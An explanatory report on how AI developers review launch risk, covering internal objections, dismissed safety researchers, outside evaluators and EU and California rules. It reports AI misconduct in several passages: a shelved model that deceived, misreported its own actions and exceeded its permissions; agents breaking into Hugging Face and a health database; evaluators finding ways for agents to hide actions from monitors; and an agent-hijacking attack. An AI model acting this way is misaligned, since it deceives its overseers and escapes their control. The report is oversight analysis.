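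A few months earlier, Meta had been planning to use fewer human reviewers. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision and a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. The documents, however, suggested that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

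Automation could help with minor changes. Software can apply the same checklist to thousands of them, which leaves human reviewers more time for the few that matter. But a questionnaire lets the product team control which facts it reports, and a team that hasn't noticed a danger won't mention it. A human reviewer can ask a question the team didn't expect. Outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's current launch review is automated.

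### A smaller launch for Grok 4

Reviewers had more success at Microsoft in August 2025. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) relays a report by The Verge that testers had found "ugly" safety problems in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft had been preparing to offer the model on its cloud service, but gave selected customers a private preview instead of launching it in full.

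Reviewers can often get this kind of compromise. Microsoft kept its relationship with xAI and gave some customers the model, while postponing most of the risk on its own service until more work was done. It probably helped that Microsoft hadn't built Grok 4, so nobody there had spent a year working on it. The decision reduced the risk to the world only a little, because xAI had already released the model.

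Microsoft had been less cautious earlier that year, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and launch of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The bad test results may explain why the company restricted another outside model within a few months, but the difference may also be due to Nadella's enthusiasm for R1.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a company cancelling a launch because of how a model behaved. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wouldn't release the model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

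In internal tests, Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking with the user. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI hasn't named. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the model's behaviour and that it sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe.

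Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became hard. This improvement may be connected to the model's faults, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep a limit. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that safety always involves a trade-off and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI hasn't published that standard, so nobody outside the company can check how far the model fell short.

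After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat faults including deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. That change may have helped to stop Astra, although OpenAI hasn't publicly linked the two.

The test results clearly gave OpenAI a reason to stop, but the public reports don't show who made the decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or the board's committee asked for it. Jain explained the decision, which suggests that the safety staff supported it. The executives may have followed their reviewers' advice or reached the same conclusion for their own reasons.

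They had several such reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another of its models had got into an Australian health database. The company had just paused some training, and Altman had publicly backed calls for slower development. Releasing a model known to exceed its permissions in the same month would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI also had another model to sell. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, an AFP report, notes that the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference the day after the announcement, at a fifth of Astra's price.

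Outside pressure alone doesn't explain the decision well. OpenAI had gone ahead with the earlier Astra model in the first days of September, despite the Hugging Face attack, but held back its successor less than four weeks later. Pressure had grown in the meantime, but the two models also differed in the behaviour that the tests measured. Most likely, the reviewers' findings gave executives a reason to stop, and public scrutiny and a substitute product made that reason easier to accept. Judging how much the findings could achieve by themselves would require a case with no scandal and no substitute.

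Meta's delay of a Muse model offers much less evidence. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned it while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as a company that already stops when it should. A reviewer's warning may well have caused the delay, but no one can credit Meta's review process until the company says who raised the concerns and what changed in the model.

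### What an objection can cost

Objecting to a launch can put a person's money, job and working conditions at risk, even when the company has good procedures on paper. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He had earlier urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and said Altman claimed to agree but changed little. When he left, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, risking the loss of shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and after a public outcry it agreed to remove such promises from its standard paperwork.

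That threat applied to people who had left, but current employees also feared retaliation. When Kokotajlo and others published an open letter in June 2024 calling for better protection for critics, several current OpenAI employees endorsed it anonymously for that reason. OpenAI pointed out that staff could use an anonymous hotline. The three people who told the Washington Post about pressure to rush GPT-4o's safety tests also asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. According to the Post's report, which the Sun Journal carried, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

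A company can also weaken its critics without punishing anyone. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. OpenAI also dissolved the team. Safety staff who can't run their experiments have less evidence to bring to a launch review, so managers may never need to overrule them.

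### The three dismissals of 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three employees, whom the Wall Street Journal named as the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. As far as is publicly known, they had not objected to a particular launch. But their work involved finding dangers in OpenAI's models and sharing evidence with outside experts, so their dismissal affects anyone who might later object to a launch.

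OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they disputed this in public, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It didn't describe the information.

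The researchers gave a different account, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes at length. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said managers told him he was being fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

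Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, the three said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

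Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it didn't punish the researchers for their opinions. In September, Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Neither lost his job immediately. The researchers' account is also plausible, because a company can tolerate general pessimism and still react badly when an employee gives outside investigators damaging details about an incident.

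In April 2024, OpenAI had reportedly fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Repeated dismissals of this kind look suspicious, but safety researchers also share more material with outsiders than most engineers do, so a company that enforced its rules fairly might still catch them more often. An independent reviewer with access to the messages could determine whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly here, and the Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice.

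Other employees have to decide what to tell outsiders before anyone settles whether the dismissals were justified. Suppose an engineer finds that a safeguard fails on one in five attacks and wants an outside expert's opinion before a launch. If three colleagues recently lost their jobs over similar contacts, and nobody has explained which message broke the rules, the engineer will probably stay silent or share too little to be useful, even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals. The company could limit the damage without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an approved assessor. Mowshowitz reports that all three researchers have since criticised OpenAI's terms for outside assessors.

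### California's claims about OpenAI's culture

California made a broader accusation when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta also said that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, and ITPro reports that he described them as showing a "loss of control".

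These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the state portrays it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour since the attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the steps he cited include detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Bonta's office, which served an investigative subpoena in September, says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to.

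The suit concerns tests inside the company, so it doesn't directly allege that managers overruled a reviewer before a launch. CBS News reports the claim that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If managers ignored a warning, reviewers lacked influence, but if staff missed it, they lacked time, skill or suspicion, and the power to veto wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's disclosures at least partly fit the second explanation, since staff who noticed suspicious activity advised that the test could continue.

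Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he complains of. To prove his claim about culture, he would need internal messages and testimony about who raised concerns and how managers responded. The case could eventually provide better evidence than any company has volunteered, though a settlement could keep most of that material private.

### Objections that stay out of sight

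The known cases are a poor guide to how often reviewers succeed. Companies announce a delay when it makes them look responsible or when customers are already waiting for the product, but they rarely disclose that they overruled a reviewer. The public usually learns of an overruled objection only if the launch goes visibly wrong or an employee reveals it.

The table gives invented figures for two companies whose reviewers each raise 40 serious objections in a year.

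| Invented figures | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 40 | 40 |
| Launches changed or delayed as a result | 36 | 4 |
| Objections overruled | 4 | 36 |
| Changes or delays that became public | 1 | 1 |
| Overruled objections that became public | 1 | 1 |

The two companies look identical from outside, with one success and one failure each, although reviewers at company A are nine times as likely to have an objection accepted. The figures also leave out objections that reviewers were afraid to raise. Company B's record would look perfect if its reviewers gave up and raised only four objections the next year, and managers accepted them all.

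Some successes of the review process become public only by accident, as when testimony in a court case revealed that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays. Failures can stay hidden for longer, as when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 and reportedly confirmed the test only in 2026, after two major news organisations had investigated.

Even a full list of outcomes could mislead, because a bad decision about a rare catastrophe usually turns out well. If managers overruled a reviewer and took a 1% chance of disaster, they would avoid disaster 99 times out of 100, and the reviewer would seem to have worried too much. It makes more sense to judge these decisions by the evidence available at the time, which requires a written record of each objection and the reply to it. Companies could publish yearly totals from those records without revealing technical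 secrets, and an auditor could interview reviewers privately to learn which objections were never written down.

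## How independent are the outside reviewers?

Outside reviewers are freer to criticise an AI company than its employees are, but they still depend on it. The company invites them, decides what they may examine and can stop working with them. No arrangement that Anthropic or OpenAI has described lets an outsider block a launch, so reviewers who object have to persuade the company or tell the public.

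Outside review takes four main forms. Some testers access a model over the internet and test what it can do. Other reviewers read the company's written argument that the risk is acceptable and look for weak points. Embedded evaluators work inside the company and use its internal systems. Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. The table shows how the five questions about independence apply to an example of each.

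| Example | Who appoints and pays? | To whom do they report? | What may they see? | Can they stop or delay a launch? | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-access testing: METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI grants access; METR takes no payment | METR's own managers | The model, its written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | No known power | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Argument review: METR on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report | Anthropic grants access; METR takes no payment | METR's own managers | The report, an internal critique and some unpublished evidence | No; the review followed the launch | Yes, unless Anthropic used its veto |
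| Embedded evaluation: METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic grants access; METR takes no payment | METR's own managers | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff can see | No known power | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| Government testing: the UK and US institutes | Governments, with the company's agreement | Their governments | Whatever the company provides | No power under the voluntary agreements | Some findings become public |

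### Testing a model through limited access

A tester with limited access can find faults that the company's staff missed, but can't see how the company made the model. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was far more than ordinary customers get, but METR's list of what it received includes no training data or source code, so it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what happened in training.

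METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top, which helps readers judge the post. A lawyer can reasonably check for trade secrets, but communications staff shouldn't have a say over a safety finding, because their job is to protect the company's reputation.

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, often using a version that isn't quite finished. In May 2025 it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic took steps against a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions, though it isn't clear how far Apollo's finding prompted them.

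Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its results page, *Scheming research*. That prevented Anthropic from presenting Apollo's tests as an endorsement. But Anthropic released the model anyway, so it evidently didn't need Apollo's approval.

Running a new test also doesn't show whether the company's reasoning is sound. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, distinguishes assessments that use independent methods from "confirmatory" ones, in which reviewers examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Residual-risk review needs both. A tester might confirm that a model can't do a dangerous task without noticing that the company's argument depends on a different task that nobody tested.

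### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's written arguments, beginning with the 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access for an outsider. METR's staff read the unredacted report, the internal critique, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below a capability threshold. They judged the redactions in the public version reasonable.

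METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't punished the model for writing down bad intentions. A model trained that way might keep the intentions but stop writing about them, so staff who monitor its reasoning would see nothing wrong.

Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is good evidence that an outsider's questions can lead a company to correct its account of its model.

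METR then tried to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview proves little, but the method is sound because employees can't repeat official answers they don't know.

An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues, and some of those in the final version were new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that the model might reason about bad goals almost by instinct, without leaving signs that Anthropic's tests would detect.

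METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw all five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had two major objections. METR thought the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring, and that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

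Some problems emerged only in private correspondence. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in an experiment that tested how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the company had reported, but METR became slightly more worried that other experiments also contained mistakes.

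METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

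An answer as broad as "unlikely" can't show that a risk is very low. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all still have chosen "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees had originally chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, summarised in METR (2026), it objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published one review of the original text and another that accounted for the expected correction.

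METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the basis of other evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't. A secret veto would have been difficult, because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way. But reviewers who know the company can suppress a report may still soften what they write, and METR wants future agreements to let the company only redact reports, not veto them.

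The reviews came too late to affect the launch. METR published the sabotage review five weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and the research review about three months after. METR (2026) acknowledges that it would have been less confident about sabotage if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to launch. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report, published in October and November, also came too late to affect a launch.

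### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depend on AI companies for early access to models, though not for their budgets. OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

Government specialists can find new security flaws in a company's product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two in the company's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

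Early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand the design, but they attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. Their findings therefore came too late to inform the decision to launch, though they could help OpenAI fix the product.

In April 2026, AISI couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's defences against cyber misuse, and that outside testers it had hired had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. Transformer argues that the public was left with only the company's word for the model's safety. That goes slightly too far, since the company also had evidence from its testers, but AISI could have provided a check that OpenAI didn't control.

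In these two cases, government testing led to better safeguards but didn't stop or delay a launch. Government testers might still have changed a launch without the public knowing, because a company that fixes a fault before release has little reason to announce that an official found it.

### The September pledges

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. Mowshowitz describes the pledge as a promise to embed evaluators with employee-level access.

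Evaluators had already worked inside both companies for short periods. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then each sent one person to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

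Under OpenAI's terms for that pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used computers that couldn't leave the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. The researchers weren't free to disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers couldn't tell whether anything important was missing.

The September pledges raised the question of who would control publication in longer projects. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose any redactions and limits on access.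 Anthropic announced its own arrangement the next day.

### How Anthropic has kept its promise

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

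CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are much better than those of a few months earlier, when Anthropic held a veto.

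The ban on architecture details could still matter. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model didn't do large amounts of hidden computation between the words it wrote, since a model could use that computation to make plans that its written reasoning didn't reveal. An evaluator who can't examine the architecture may have to accept the company's assurance. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to protect its designs, but it could let one METR specialist inspect them under stricter rules.

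Other evaluators have weaker rights because Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where reviewers examine a narrow question and need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier so far, although Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

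Anthropic has set out four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic also compares its arrangement with outside evaluators to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

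In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes another objection to the comparison with bank examiners. He argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners.

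METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his point. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Six people with continuing access can do far more than three could in six days, but they will still have to choose what to leave unread. They could make their reports more useful by listing what they didn't examine.

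### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with the four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, and each assessor has a different job and different terms. A dash in the table means that the announcements quoted in the press and by Mowshowitz don't include that term.

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
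| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | – |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results, safety case documents and researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
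| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, in order to monitor and debug training | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The project is a real test because these claims can turn out to be false. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

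OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo can speak to, and Apollo can't freely publish what they say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but the public wouldn't learn that the monitor had been off.

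METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled its scope.

Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than review. Its researchers will use their own tools to help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make models safer, but people who help fix a model become partly responsible for it, so somebody else should judge the result.

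### Do OpenAI's terms match Altman's pledge?

Mowshowitz thinks they don't, because the assessors are there for short pilots, can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and can't talk to whomever they like. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed add that the company could easily hide whatever it wants.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case and adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it has a reason to be hostile, but the terms the article criticises largely match those in the assessors' own announcements. The article also quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI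 acknowledged that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This gap is probably more serious than the missing Slack messages. An evaluator could find out whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the final test results before a launch, whether leadership overruled it, and whether staff switched on every promised safeguard. This would take documents and interviews more than new research. Transluce's project planned for 2027 comes closest to such a check, because it would cover how test results affect release decisions.

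OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It says it developed the rules with input from the assessors, to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It also says the industry has yet to agree on norms for embedded assessment. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get enough evidence to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". OpenAI says the projects also support its commitment to independent assessments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

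AI companies reasonably fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But security justifies company laptops and supervised offices better than it justifies choosing which employees an assessor may interview. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, and it gave METR much wider access a month earlier. OpenAI's terms fall short of employee-level access, though its assessors can see far more than an ordinary outside tester.

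### How reviewers still depend on the company

Even METR's arrangement with Anthropic exists because Anthropic wants it. A company can choose an assessor whose methods suit it, or set a question that leaves out its worst problem. It can also let an agreement expire after a critical report without saying why, since pilots often end.

Payment is the most visible kind of dependence, and METR has largely avoided it. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for these reviews, although companies have provided free access and tokens, the units in which model use is measured. It also reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing any one company's cooperation.

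Even a reviewer with generous donors can't study unreleased models unless a company gives it access. In Apollo's published list of system card assessments, 12 of the 16 entries concern OpenAI, so most of that work would disappear if OpenAI stopped inviting Apollo. Nothing suggests that Apollo has softened a finding for this reason, but it has to negotiate with OpenAI from a weak position.

### Ways to make reviewers less dependent

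Pooled funding would separate an assessor's income from the company it assesses. Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on training, and the fund would pay the assessors. This would do more for the independence of commercial assessors than for that of METR, which already takes no fees. It would do little to improve assessors' access, because a company could pay its share and still refuse an interview.

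If a third party assigned the assessors, companies couldn't choose lenient ones. In the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, random assignment was part of a package that made the auditors' reports far more truthful. Random assignment would be harder in AI because very few organisations can do this work, and a biosecurity group would be a poor choice for studying deception. An independent body could instead choose from a list of qualified assessors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has some of this role, since it can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

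Guaranteed publication would also keep companies from suppressing reviewers' reports. METR's terms at Anthropic are the best current example, since Anthropic cannot veto publication and METR can criticise the redactions. A guarantee should also set a deadline, because a company could otherwise take months to check a report for secrets.

With standing access, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate before each project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early version of this idea. METR assessed AI agents inside participating companies and asked whether they had the means, motive and opportunity to run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to recur periodically, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model unreleased. Outsiders would also notice if a company dropped out of a regular review.

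Outside evaluators can also hide their test questions from the whole company, as Google's separate testers hide theirs from the model's builders. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes such tests and quotes three Google DeepMind employees who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the questions protects a test's results but doesn't give the evaluator more access to the company.

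Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants audits that combine several of these protections. He launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI's founding framework, which had 47 co-authors, defines four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research. Companies now use "independent assessment" for both a few weeks of limited tests and months of work inside the company, so publishing an audit's level could show readers how much confidence it deserves. Governments could make such audits compulsory, so that companies no longer choose whether to have one.

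None of these measures alone would give an assessor a vote on a launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims, which leaves the decision with the company. Giving assessors a veto would raise the same problem as giving one to the Safety Advisory Group, because the company would still choose who held it. A small nonprofit might also not want to be responsible for cancelling a product worth billions.

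A company could instead promise not to launch a model until an outside assessor had tested the final version and delivered its findings. The assessor would have a deadline so that it couldn't delay the launch indefinitely. The company could still reject the findings, but it would have to read them first. Under this rule, AISI would have had a chance to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before the public got the model.

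## What does the law require of the review?

The European Union's code of practice is the strictest of the main sets of rules on reviewing remaining risk. A company that follows it must determine that a model's risk is acceptable before releasing the model, and must usually have outsiders test it. California requires a company to publish a description of its review and follow that description. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside audits but isn't legally binding. All three leave the launch decision with the company.

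| Rules | Must the company find the residual risk acceptable before release? | Must reviewers be independent? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, by criteria the company writes | Outsiders must test the model, with two exceptions | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's frontier AI law | It must describe how it decides; the law sets no limit | It must describe how it uses third parties | The state attorney general |
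| White House accord | Not mentioned | Yes, for checks on whether controls work | An auditor and a board committee |

### Accepting risk under the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can propose another adequate way to comply. The Act itself doesn't require outside evaluators.

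The safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to write down in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also add a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later becomes more capable, or people get around its safeguards. A company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, assess the risk again, and take measures such as restricting or withholding the model.

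This duty applies to development and internal use as well as sale. However, the Code requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market, so a company could start using a model internally after lighter tests. The company also writes the criteria for its own review. It has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the Office might accept lenient criteria if the justification is plausible.

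The Code is stricter about updates than most company policies. If a company deliberately makes a change that materially undermines its case for accepting the risk, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also normally send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models every six months, which limits how long small changes can add up unnoticed.

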